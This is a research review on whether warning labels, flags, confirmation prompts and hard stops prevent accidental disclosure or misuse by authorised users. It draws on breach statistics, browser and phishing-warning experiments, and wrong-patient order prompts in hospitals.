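# Do Warning Labels and Flags Reduce Inadvertent Misuse by Trusted Users?

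## What is inadvertent misuse, and how could a label prevent it?

Inadvertent misuse occurs when a person unintentionally breaks the conditions on restricted material while handling or transferring it. In 2016, for example, a company that ran staff benefits for Google mistakenly emailed sensitive information about Google employees to the wrong recipient. The company needed such data to do its job. *What Do You Think About Your Company's Leaks?* (Bertrand, Boudaoud and Riveill, 2020) lists this incident among several accidental leaks, including one in 2008 when Norway's tax agency mistakenly sent nine media groups CDs with confidential information on nearly four million adults.

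Restricted material, such as a payroll file, a patient's record or a secret document, is information or an object that only some people may hold, or that people may use or pass on only under certain conditions. A trusted user is a person authorised to hold or work with it. Access rules do little to prevent accidents by trusted users, who have already satisfied those rules. Organisations therefore add stamps, banners and pop-up questions, hoping that people will catch their own errors. The evidence on whether they do comes from several fields, including product safety, computer security, hospital medicine and the handling of classified documents.

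### Four causes of a wrongful transfer

The same email can reach the same wrong address for quite different reasons, and a label bears on only some of them.

A slip happens when someone intends the right action but carries it out wrongly, as when a payroll clerk means to write to one colleague and picks another with a similar name from the address list. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), a paper on why people fail in security tasks, takes the term from the psychologist James Reason. Reason distinguished slips from lapses, in which someone forgets a planned step, and from mistakes, in which the plan itself could not have achieved its goal. A lapse, such as forgetting to delete the salary column before sending a spreadsheet, can be grouped with slips when judging labels, because the person knew the rule and meant to follow it.

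Not knowing about a restriction is closer to what Reason called a mistake. For example, a new employee forwards a file to a contractor as planned, unaware that contractors aren't allowed to see it.

Another kind of misuse is the knowing shortcut, where an employee knowingly breaks a rule to get work done, with no wish to harm anyone. Bertrand and colleagues describe how security mechanisms take up people's time and frustrate them, which leads some to start bypassing the rules. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether someone took a shortcut or didn't know the rule. In *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*, Guernsey's data-protection regulator, the ODPA, attributed several breaches in late 2025 to people using personal email accounts for work. Some of those people may have known they were breaking a policy, and others may never have heard of it.

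Malice, the remaining cause, covers the employee who wants the material to get out, or who takes it for gain or revenge.

Bertrand and colleagues call a leak intentional when the person acts with full knowledge of the facts, which includes deliberately bypassing a security mechanism. By this definition, even a well-meaning employee's shortcut is intentional, and only slips and ignorance count as inadvertent misuse.

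Ignorance is the easiest of the four for a label to correct, because the person wants to comply and lacks only a fact that the label can supply. Slips are harder for a label to prevent. The payroll clerk already knows that her file is confidential, so she learns nothing from the word CONFIDENTIAL at the top. Her mistake is in the address, and a notice will help only if it draws her attention to the recipient as she sends the file. Something similar probably holds for a 2011 leak at the consultancy Sogeti, also on the list that Bertrand and colleagues compiled. A file with the salaries, raises and performance comments of 298 employees was emailed to those same employees. Showing the number of recipients on the screen would have addressed that error more directly than any stamp on the file.

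A label is less useful against shortcuts, because an employee who takes one already knows the rule. It may remove the excuse of ignorance, but a quicker permitted route would probably prevent more shortcuts. A label does not stop a malicious insider, and it may even help one find what is worth taking.

### How common the accidents are

The official counts come from data-protection regulators. They cover only personal data, and they omit misdirected messages that nobody noticed or reported.

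The United Kingdom's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), received 17,431 breach reports in the financial year 2025/26, up 40% from 12,412 the year before, according to the ICO's *Performance overview*. The rise is weak evidence that staff have become more careless, because the total includes everything from ransomware to lost paperwork. The ICO's *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026) also refers to a large-scale incident reported in the second quarter, which may account for part of the increase.

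For accidents, the more useful figure is the share of each incident type. The ICO's *Incident types* defines "data emailed to incorrect recipient" as an email containing personal data about one or more people that goes to the wrong address. Misdirected post and fax share a separate entry. Inadequate redaction and failure to use blind carbon copy (bcc), which hides recipients' addresses from one another, each have their own. Some entries mix accident with intent. For example, "unauthorised access" covers both individuals who unlawfully look at or disclose information and outsiders who force their way into a system. The ICO also cautions that its staff assign each report a single type "as a best fit", even where several factors contributed.

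Emailing, posting or faxing personal information to the wrong person was the most common type of breach reported to the ICO in 2024/25, according to Decision Marketing's *Complaints to the ICO soar as performance takes a hit*, which cites the regulator's annual report. It made up just over 18% of breaches, or more than 2,200 reports. In the first quarter of 2024, misdirected email alone accounted for 18% of 2,970 incidents, according to Huggins Law's *ICO Statistics on Data Security Incidents*.

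Australia's totals are far smaller, partly because organisations there must report a breach only when it is likely to result in serious harm to the people affected, a threshold explained in Gliddon's (2026) *OAIC recorded highest ever number of data breaches in 2025*. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) received 532 notifications in the first half of 2025 and attributed 193 of them to human error, according to Bright Law's *Privacy Notifiable Data Breach dashboard*. IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs* gives 194 human-error breaches out of 670 notifications for the second half. The number of human-error breaches hardly changed, but their share fell from about 36% to 29% because malicious attacks rose from 308 to 405.

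These figures use "human error" fairly narrowly. When an employee clicks on a phishing email and lets a criminal in, the OAIC counts the breach as an attack. Sparke Helmore's *OAIC's Notifiable Data Breaches statistic dashboard* lists 44% of the human-error breaches in the first half of 2025 as emails to the wrong recipient, 22% as unintended releases or publications and 9% as failures to use bcc. That makes about 85 misdirected emails, or 16% of all notifications. This is close to the British share, but the reporting rules differ too much for the similarity to be strong evidence.

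Smaller regulators see the same pattern. Emails sent to the wrong recipients were still the most common breach in Guernsey in early 2026, according to the ODPA's *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics*.

None of these counts separates slips from ignorance, and none includes the number of emails sent correctly, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. They do show that the most common accident is misaddressing. In many such cases the sender presumably knew the material was confidential, so a marking on the document would have added little.

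### Labels, flags, prompts and stops

*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) distinguishes notices and dialogs, which leave the choice to the user, from measures that remove the risk by design or make the risky option impossible. Most tools used to prevent accidental disclosure leave the choice to the user, but they differ in what triggers them and how much they interrupt.

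| Form | What it is | Does it interrupt? | Can the user go ahead alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | A fixed notice of a hazard or restriction on an object, document or screen | No | Yes |
| Marking | A standard label for the restriction level of a document or object, such as SECRET | No | Yes |
| Flag | A notice that a system attaches to a particular item because it judged that item sensitive | Only if it comes with a prompt | Yes |
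| Prompt | A message that asks for a response before the action goes ahead | Yes | Usually |
| Hard stop | A control that prevents the action | Yes | No |

A passive notice is a label or flag that stays in view without interrupting the task. Cranor places security messages on a scale from passive, such as an icon that changes colour and is easy to ignore, to active, where the user cannot continue without responding. Her example of an active warning is the Firefox browser's anti-phishing tool, which blocked a suspect website unless the user clicked a link to override the recommendation. An override here means any decision to go ahead despite a warning, where the system permits it.

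A person usually applies a marking under a rule, and the marking stays with the document. A flag instead depends on a system's assessment of the particular item, so the system can flag something acceptable or miss something restricted.

A marking can also work without anyone reading it. Under mandatory access control, which Bertrand and colleagues describe, the system assigns labels such as "secret" to files and opens them only to people with the right clearance. When such a system prevents a leak, it does so by blocking access, so the case is not evidence that people heed markings.

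Cranor notes that specialists regard warnings as a last resort, for hazards that a system cannot fully remove. Misdirected email is often such a hazard, because software can detect an unusual address but only the sender knows whom she meant to write to. Under Microsoft's guidelines for security warnings, as summarised by Korka and colleagues, a warning should interrupt users only when their involvement is necessary, and should appear only if they can realistically make a better-informed choice. Asking the sender about an unusual recipient meets both conditions. If no outsider may ever have a certain file, the sender's judgement adds nothing, and blocking the email is the more natural design.

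### Where a warning can fail

A warning must get through several stages to prevent an accident. The psychologist Michael Wogalter set these out in his communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) describes a source sending a message through a channel to a receiver, who must notice the warning, keep paying attention to it, and then understand and remember it. The receiver's beliefs and attitudes come next, followed by motivation and finally behaviour. A failure at any stage can end the process. The surroundings also matter, including the lighting, other text on the label and people nearby.

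Cranor's framework adapts this model to computers. She added interference, because an attacker or a technical fault may keep a message from arriving as intended, and capability, because designers sometimes ask people to do things they cannot do.

Suppose the payroll clerk's mail program puts a flag beside any address outside the company. The flag can help only if it appears, and it won't appear if the wrong recipient is a colleague. She must then notice it while her mind is on the message. Cranor argues that the more passive a notice is, the more easily other activity distracts people from it, and cites an eye-tracking study in which most visitors to secure websites did not look for the browser's lock icon. Repetition makes the problem worse because people respond less to a warning they see again and again, an effect called habituation.

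The clerk has to understand what the flag means and know what to do about it, which is why Cranor recommends specific instructions. "Check recipients" is less specific than a line naming the outside address.

She must also believe that the flag applies to her. Earlier false alarms make her less likely to believe it, and expertise may do the same. Cranor observes that experienced users understand complicated warnings better, but may be more inclined to second-guess them and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the risk is small. Trusted users often know their material well, so this tendency may matter more for them than for the general public.

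Even a clerk who believes the flag may not act on it. She may care more about the deadline than the risk, or she may see no other way to deliver the file. Cranor calls the second problem a "gulf of execution", the design theorist Don Norman's term for the gap between what people intend to do and the means a system gives them to do it.

Small losses at each stage add up quickly, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that a flag appears on 90% of wrong actions, that users notice it 80% of the time, that 90% of those who notice it understand it, and that 70% of those who understand it believe it and act on it. The share of wrong actions prevented is then

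0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.4536,

or about 45%. Out of 1,000 wrong actions, 900 receive a flag, users notice 720 of those flags and understand 648, and about 454 end in a correction. The other 546 go through, although no stage did worse than 70%.

Improving the weakest stage helps most. If 90% of those who understood the flag acted on it, prevention would rise to 58%, whereas showing the flag on every wrong action would raise it only to 50%. This calculation is simplified. Cranor warns against treating her framework as strictly linear, since people may skip or repeat steps. The calculation also assumes that nobody in the example would have caught the error unaided, so it overstates the flag's effect if some people would have.

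Experiments on warnings often measure the narrower heed rate, which is the share of warnings after which the person takes the safer course. In the invented case it is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 50%. If the flag appeared on only half of the wrong actions, the heed rate would still be 50%, but the share of accidents prevented would drop to 25%.

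## How well do product labels and computer security warnings work?

Researchers have run many experiments on product labels and computer warnings. The more useful ones measure separately whether people noticed a warning and whether they acted on it. This matters for restricted material because a trusted user can read a warning and still leak the file by sending it.

### Product labels

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), by Purmehdi and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of 243 effect sizes from 66 articles. Effect sizes put different kinds of outcome on one scale so that the results of many studies can be combined. Several earlier meta-analyses had left many questions open.

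*Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox, Wogalter and colleagues, 1997) analysed only behaviour and found that people who received a warning acted more safely on average than people who did not. *Meta-Analyses of the Effectiveness of Warning Labels* (Argo and Main, 2004) examined five outcomes separately: attention, reading and comprehension, recall, judgement and compliance. A label can do well on one outcome and badly on another. For example, vivid design affected whether people noticed a label, while compliance depended on how inconvenient the safe action was.

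Studies of recall, which is easier to measure than behaviour, show positive but modest results. Mostafa (2016), in *Do Consumers Recall Products’ Warning Labels?*, pooled data on 1,882 people and found an average effect size of 0.34. This result is only for recall, and people can remember a warning and still ignore it.

Other meta-analyses measure what people intend to do. UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* summarises one on warnings in e-cigarette packaging and advertising. These effects are real gains, but people who intend to quit may not quit. Grummon and colleagues combined 23 experiments on sugary-drink warnings, with more than 16,000 participants, and concluded that such labels could deter consumption. A shopper who buys lemonade after reading the label has made a deliberate choice about her own health, so these results bear more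 on persuasion than on accidents.

The most useful finding for an office is probably that people follow a warning more often when doing so is easy. In *Effects of Cost and Social Influence on Warning Compliance*, Wogalter, Allison and McKenna (1989) gave people a chemistry task with instructions that warned them to wear a mask and gloves. More of them complied when the equipment was within reach than when they had to fetch it. Researchers call the time, effort and inconvenience of following a warning the cost of compliance.

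Heeding a flag takes the payroll clerk with the wrong address in her email little effort if she only has to reread one line. It takes much more if she has to move the file to a secure portal and wait for the recipient to register. People in two organisations could therefore heed the same flag at quite different rates, even if everyone noticed and believed it.

Wording and colour also affect how well product warnings work, according to research that Felt, Ainslie and colleagues reviewed in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) before designing a computer warning. People are more likely to follow "open a window" than "use in a well-ventilated room", and they find red warnings faster and heed them more often than black or green ones. Information is less effective without a clear instruction. For example, shoppers who read nutritional labels do not always choose the healthier product.

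### Browser warnings

Web browsers provide far more behavioural data than product labels do, because the software can count every warning and every response. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25,405,944 warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox in mid-2013. The data came from the ordinary browsing of users who had agreed to share it.

There were three types of full-page warnings. Malware warnings appeared for sites that could infect the computer, and phishing warnings appeared for fake sites that trick people into giving up passwords or other information. Certificate (SSL) warnings appeared when the browser could not confirm a website's identity, which can happen when an attacker intercepts the connection or when the site owner sets up the server incorrectly.

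Users overrode about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and up to a quarter of Chrome's. They overrode 33.0% of Firefox's certificate warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's. The heed rates were therefore:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware site | 92.8% | 76.8% |
| Phishing site | 90.9% | 82.0% |
| Certificate problem | 67.0% | 29.8% |

These results contradicted a common view among security specialists that users ignore nearly every warning. But two-thirds of the warnings in the data were Chrome certificate warnings, so users overrode roughly half of all warnings. Firefox's certificate figure is based on only about 11,000 warnings, all shown to people using pre-release versions.

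The study had no comparison group without warnings, so some people who left might have left anyway. But it seems unlikely that many would have abandoned a page they had just asked for if they hadn't seen a warning.

False alarms probably explain part of the difference between warning types. The list used for malware and phishing warnings was almost always right, so overriding those warnings was nearly always a mistake. Certificate warnings were much less reliable. Earlier research had found that setup errors triggered false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites. A user who overrode one of these false warnings had done nothing dangerous, but that override lowers the heed rate as much as overriding a warning about a real attack.

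Chrome's certificate warnings had a higher override rate than Firefox's partly because Chrome repeated the warning at every visit to a faulty site, whereas Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to accept the site. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. The same behavior counts as overriding one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome. Chrome also gave users no option to continue to certain important sites. If users would have heeded all of those warnings anyway, this second difference could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

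Users decided quickly whether to override Chrome's certificate warning. Among those who overrode it, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Users opened the help text on only 1.6% of the warnings. Many people still reacted to what the warning said. Users overrode 81.8% of the warnings about an unrecognised certificate issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Repetition may have contributed to this difference, since the issuer error was also the most common.

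Technical skill did not reliably make people more careful. The study's measure of technical skill was use of the Linux operating system. Firefox users on Linux overrode 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. Windows users overrode Chrome's malware warnings more often than Linux users did, and an operating system is only a rough guide to skill. Still, the phishing result fits Cranor's suggestion that experienced users may second-guess warnings.

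All these warnings interrupted the user. Passive notices have done much worse in small laboratory studies that Akhawe and Felt review. Egelman and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people who believed they were in a study about shopping. Of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 90% fell for the attack, compared with 45% of those who saw its interrupting warning and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning. In another study, with 28 participants, a browser indicator for sites whose identity had been checked more thoroughly had no effect on people's decisions. That indicator resembles a document marking in form, since it shows a status and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion.

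Laboratory experiments can also understate how well warnings work. In one experiment, 80% of participants overrode a Firefox certificate warning, but 46% of participants said afterwards that they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

### What changed when Google redesigned its warning

Chrome users heeded the certificate warning at a low rate, so Google redesigned it, and Felt and colleagues tested the new version before its release. The old text referred to a certificate from "an entity that is not trusted by your computer's operating system". The new version was titled "Your connection is not private" and warned in one sentence that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards.

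The layout also changed. In the old version, the safe and unsafe choices looked equally prominent. The new version had a bright blue button for leaving the site, and users had to click a plain grey link marked "Advanced" before they could see the option to continue. Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, meaning that the page's appearance steers users toward one choice even if they don't read the text.

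To separate the effect of the words from that of the layout, they randomly assigned users of pre-release Chrome to four versions, with more than 4,000 warnings in each group:

| Text | Layout | Heed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone raised the heed rate by 1.2 percentage points, and adding the new layout in grey raised it by a further 26.2 points. The team had considered a yellow background because safety standards associate the colour with caution, but it did slightly worse than grey.

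After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty is unlikely to explain the improvement. The before-and-after comparison covers tens of millions of warnings, and the randomised test gives good reason to attribute the rise to the design.

The experiment did not test the blue button and the hidden link separately. Felt and colleagues estimated that extra hurdles like the hidden link have an effect of 2 to 15%, depending on how complicated they are. Akhawe and Felt had found that users heeded Chrome's malware warning, which took two clicks to override, less often than Firefox's, which took one. The prominent safe button therefore probably accounted for much of the experiment's effect, though nobody has shown how much.

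People did not understand the new warning much better than the old one. In a survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers. With the new text, 49.2% chose correctly, compared with 37.7% for the old Chrome text and the 50% expected from guessing. The team had wanted users to make informed decisions and regarded compliance without understanding as second best.

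This is an important limitation for restricted material. Steering people towards one button works when that choice is nearly always safer, as it is on a suspect website. But the payroll clerk may send files to outside auditors every week, and most of those emails are legitimate. A bright "Cancel" button would not help her tell a right address from a wrong one, and if she clicked it every time, she could not send the legitimate files.

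The chemistry experiment made safe behaviour easier by putting gloves within reach, while Chrome made unsafe behaviour slightly harder. Both changed what people did without making the danger any clearer. An email system could do both by offering to remove an unexpected recipient with one click and requiring the sender to confirm that person's name before going ahead.

### Warnings inside email

Browser warnings appear after someone has clicked a link. Email programs can warn people before they click, and where they place the warning matters a good deal.

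Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019), in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, asked 701 online participants to go through ten emails and report whether the links worked. Three emails contained phishing links. Without a warning, participants clicked 77% of those links. A banner at the top of the email reduced this to 44%, and a warning beside the link reduced it to 34%, or 30% if the warning appeared only when the pointer moved over the link.

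The largest improvement came from disabling the original link, so that anyone who wanted to continue had to click the true web address inside the warning. Petelka and colleagues call this forced attention. With it, participants clicked 16% of phishing links when the warning was always visible and 9% when it appeared as they hovered over the link.

People who saw the banner held the pointer over phishing links for longer than those who saw a warning beside the link, apparently looking for the problem, but they clicked the links more often. They had noticed the warning but could not use it to make the right decision. A notice that an email "contains sensitive data" could cause the same difficulty for a sender if it does not identify the attachment or recipient concerned.

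The exact percentages depend on an unusual task that gave participants a reason to click every link. A full-page browser warning reduced clicks through to the phishing site to 12%, but participants may have taken the warning as proof that the link was broken and moved on. *Restricting the Link*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers (Petelka, Berens and colleagues), compares the forced click with a short delay before the link becomes active. Used alone, the forced click prevented more phishing clicks than the delay.

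Field tests give better estimates of what happens at work. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times, those with a short warning 1,427 times and those with a detailed warning 1,289 times. Warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds, and the difference between short and detailed versions was not statistically significant. The pattern was the same for the more serious mistakes of submitting a password or activating an unsafe attachment.

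Training did less well in the same company. Half the employees were assigned to see a training page whenever they fell for a simulated phishing email. Over the whole period, that half clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the other half. Some who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month trial with over 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation, in which training also had limited value. A warning has the advantage of arriving with the email, before the employee decides whether to click.

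The most detailed comparison of email warnings comes from a German university hospital. In *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025) divided 7,044 staff email accounts into 12 groups of 587 and sent them all a phishing email about a cafeteria voucher. In the group without any countermeasure, 16.5% submitted something on a fake login page. The table shows how far each measure reduced that rate.

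| Measure | Reduction in logins |
|---|---|
| EXTERNAL in the subject line | 17%, not significant |
| EXTERNAL in the sender field | 24%, not significant |
| EXTERNAL as a banner in the email | 53% |
| EXTERNAL in all three places | 58% |
| Plain-text phishing warning | 80% |
| Coloured phishing warning | 83% |
| Coloured warning, with the sender's name replaced | 94% |
| Link disabled, so that staff had to copy it | 61% |
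| Warning page after the click | 44% |
| Delivery to the spam folder | 90% |

A tag such as EXTERNAL is much like a marking, since it appears on every message from outside the organisation, whereas the explicit banners are flags on emails that the system classes as suspicious.

An "external" tag in a banner cut logins by half. heise online's press account, *Study*, calls external tagging "largely ineffective", but that fits only the tags in the subject line and sender field. Even the banner tag did less than a direct warning about phishing. Much of a hospital's email normally comes from outside addresses, so the tag gives staff little reason to suspect one message more than another.

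The explicit warnings had an advantage that they would not have in daily use, since every phishing email in those groups carried one. Real filters miss some. If a filter recognised 60% of phishing emails and its banner cut logins on those by 80%, the overall reduction would be

0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48,

or 48%. A banner on every outside email would do slightly better at 53%, provided that staff kept responding to it as they did in the test. That is doubtful for a notice that they would see many times a day. Tolsdorf and colleagues did not track false alarms either, and they regard their results as a likely upper limit.

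The effect of the warning page that appeared after a click also varied by staff group. It cut logins by 69% in a mixed group that included technical, kitchen and cleaning staff, but by only 12% among medical staff, which could have been due to chance. The explicit banners worked in every group. An organisation that tested a weaker notice only on its office staff could therefore misjudge how its clinicians would respond.

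### Warnings about giving information away

The strongest evidence so far comes from phishing warnings, but these concern a hostile sender or website. Experiments on disclosure are more relevant to restricted material, and their results are less encouraging.

In *Priming and Warnings Are Not Effective to Prevent Social Engineering Attacks*, Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017) asked visitors to a Dutch shopping district for their email address and part of their bank account number, among other things. They warned some people beforehand not to disclose personal information. About four in five people gave an email address, and more than two in five gave the bank digits. The warning did not reduce disclosure and may even have increased it.

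The warning may have failed because its advice was general, while the request came from a particular researcher who presumably seemed harmless. A shopper could agree that people should protect their bank details and still see no danger in this questionnaire. In C-HIP terms, she would have noticed and understood the warning without believing it applied to her. A banner reminding staff to "protect confidential information" might fail in the same way if it appeared on every email.

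A warning's effect also depends on how sensitive people think the data is. In *Reducing Online Identity Disclosure Using Warnings*, Carpenter, Zhu and Kolimi (2014) found that on-screen warnings reduced disclosure, but less for email addresses than for driver's licence numbers. Most people give out their email address routinely and probably don't think of it as sensitive.

The Huntsville result suggests that a warning has less influence when people already consider the information harmless. This is a problem for restriction labels, which should be most useful on material whose sensitivity isn't obvious, such as a staff rota or an ordinary-looking list of reference numbers. The label may need to explain the restriction as well as state it, and Felt and colleagues' work on comprehension shows how hard that is to do in a sentence or two.

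Browser and phishing warnings avoid part of this difficulty because they alert users to something surprising, that a site or message may be an attack. They therefore mostly provide evidence about correcting ignorance, not about preventing slips like the payroll clerk's, where no attacker has left traces for software to detect.

Browser warnings and restriction labels also protect different people. Someone who heeds a browser warning usually protects her own computer, money or password, while someone who follows a restriction label takes trouble for the sake of a patient, a colleague or an institution. Workplace phishing falls in between, because a stolen password can harm the employer as much as the employee.

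People may be more likely to heed a warning when they have something personal at stake. In a 2007 study that Akhawe and Felt describe, Schechter and colleagues showed 57 people a certificate warning as they logged in to a bank website. Some used their own passwords, while others played a role with invented ones. Overall, 53% overrode the warning, compared with 36% of those using their own passwords.

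The experiment does not predict how staff would treat other people's records, which are neither their own money nor an invented account. Professional duty or fear of discipline could make an employee as careful with a patient's file as with her own bank login. Without such motives, the effort of complying could matter more, because a clerk who stops to check an address loses her own time, while a wrong address mainly harms the people whose salaries are in the file.

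## Do alerts stop trained staff from acting on the wrong record?

A doctor who orders a drug for the wrong patient makes much the same mistake as the payroll clerk who picks the wrong name from her address list. Both have permission for the task, know the rules, and believe they have the right person. The wrong order is usually a slip, and researchers have tested ways of preventing it on thousands of clinicians. Hospital ordering is a closer test for misdirected files than any phishing experiment because nobody is trying to deceive the doctor or the clerk.

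Clinicians order drugs, scans and blood tests through an electronic health record, and each order goes to the patient whose record is open. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviewed 15 papers, one of which attributed more than 80% of wrong-patient orders to interruptions and 10% to choosing the wrong item in a list. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical sequence, in which a clinician switches between records to deal with an interruption, stays in the wrong one, and enters her orders there.

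Opening the wrong record can cause serious harm even when nobody places an order. Weatherford and colleagues describe a case in which staff let a man in cardiac arrest die because they had opened another patient's record and followed its "do not resuscitate" order.

### Counting the errors that clinicians correct

Staff report very few of these mistakes. Voluntary reports once suggested about nine wrong-patient orders a year at the average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. To get a better count, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched the ordering system's own data for a pattern they called retract-and-reorder:

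1. A clinician places an order for a patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within 10 minutes.
3. Within the next 10 minutes, the same clinician places the order for a different patient.

Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that an order cancelled so quickly was probably an error, and that whatever changed in the replacement shows what was wrong. A new dose suggests that the original dose was wrong, and a new patient suggests that the original order was for the wrong person.

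To check the measure, researchers telephoned clinicians soon after the computer detected an event. Of 223 detected events, 170 were real wrong-patient orders, which gives a positive predictive value of 76.2% (95% confidence interval 70.6% to 81.9%).

Adelman and colleagues then applied the measure to four hospitals and estimated that clinicians had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders. About one clinician in six had made the mistake at least once. Because the measure detected thousands of errors and only a handful were reported, regulators' counts of misdirected email may also be far too low.

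The measure finds only the errors that clinicians notice and correct within minutes, and nobody knows what share of all wrong-patient orders these are. The measure could therefore make a safeguard look worse or better than it is.

Suppose clinicians place 100 wrong orders and catch 60 of them in time, so the measure counts 60. If a photograph then prevents 20 of the 100 and helps clinicians catch 75% of the remaining 80, the measure still counts 60, although uncaught errors have halved from 40 to 20. The count can also fall without making any patient safer, if a prompt only helps clinicians notice a minute earlier what they would have noticed anyway.

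Researchers generally answer that near misses and harmful errors have the same causes, so whatever reduces one should reduce the other. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*. The argument is plausible for interruptions, which can lead to either, but less certain for prompts, because clinicians who quickly correct their own errors may also be the ones who read prompts carefully.

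### Asking clinicians to confirm the patient

In the second part of their study, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three versions of the ordering system. The trial ran from December 2010 to June 2011 and covered 901,776 ordering sessions. A session is a series of orders that one clinician places for one patient.

Two of the versions added a prompt. One showed the patient's name, gender and age when the clinician opened the order screen, and required one click to confirm them. The other required the clinician to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open.

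| Version | Odds ratio for a retract-and-reorder event | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 1 (comparison group) | |
| One-click identity check | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Re-entry of identifiers | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.71 |

Because these events are rare, the odds ratios are almost the same as ratios of rates, so the one-click check cut events by about 16% and re-entry cut them by about 40%. The interval for the one-click check reaches nearly to 1, so its true effect could have been very small. The intervals for the two prompts do not overlap.

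The effect on real errors may have been larger. About 24% of the events that the measure detects are not wrong-patient orders, and a prompt about identity has no obvious reason to change how often those occur. If it left them unchanged, the 40% fall in all events came entirely from the real errors, which would have fallen by

0.40 / 0.762 = 0.525,

or about 52%. The same calculation gives 21% for the one-click check.

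Both prompts dealt with the same few facts about the patient, so the difference probably lies in what the clinician had to do. She can click a box without reading it, but to type a patient's initials and age she has to recall that patient or look at the screen. If the wrong record is open, details she types from memory will usually not match it. If she copies them from the screen, she at least has to look at whose record it is. Petelka and colleagues forced attention in a similar way, by making people click on the true web address.

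*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports a similar result from re-entry at a second hospital, in the Bronx. Emergency clinicians had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth, and near misses fell by 35% over eight weeks. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the department could have contributed. Garrod and colleagues report that some of the hospital's clinicians said they had noticed a wrong selection even before the prompt appeared. If so, expecting a check may make people more careful, at least while the check is new.

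Re-entry added 6.6 seconds to each session in the randomised trial and 6.2 seconds in the Bronx, although clinicians who knew the system well needed about four.

Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting wrong-patient orders in a computerized provider order entry system*, tested a prompt that took less effort than typing. It appeared at the start of every ordering session in five New York emergency departments and showed the patient's full name, date of birth and record number. Clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity and close the prompt.

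Wrong-patient orders fell 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, according to a summary by NEJM Journal Watch. That is one fewer error for about every 1,700 orders. Clinicians usually took longer than the minimum delay, and each prevented error took 1.5 hours of physicians' time. Spread over everyone, this added 2.1 minutes per shift, which many hospitals might accept to prevent an error that can kill someone, but an office might not accept to prevent a rota going to the wrong person.

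The 30% reduction is roughly twice what the one-click check achieved in the randomised trial, but the delay may not be the reason. Green and colleagues did not randomise clinicians; they compared periods before and after the change, using other groups as controls. Their study also covered only emergency departments, where errors are more frequent, and its alert displayed different identifiers from the one in the trial.

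When Green and colleagues followed the departments for longer, the benefit shrank. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) cites the study as an example of alert fatigue, the hospital term for habituation to alerts.

### Photographs in the record

Salmasian and colleagues looked for a way to identify the patient without interrupting anyone. Their emergency department in Boston began systematically photographing patients at registration in July 2018, and the health record displayed the picture in a banner at the top of the screen. This is a passive notice, like those that performed badly in browsers.

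They analysed 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients. Clinicians had a photograph in view for 23% of the orders. The rate of retract-and-reorder events was 186 per 100,000 orders without a photograph and 133 per 100,000 with one. The unadjusted difference is

186 − 133 = 53 per 100,000,

or about one event fewer for every 1,900 orders. That is close to the saving from Green and colleagues' delayed prompt, and it took no time from the clinicians. The hospital spent less than $1,600 on six handheld devices to take the pictures, plus staff time.

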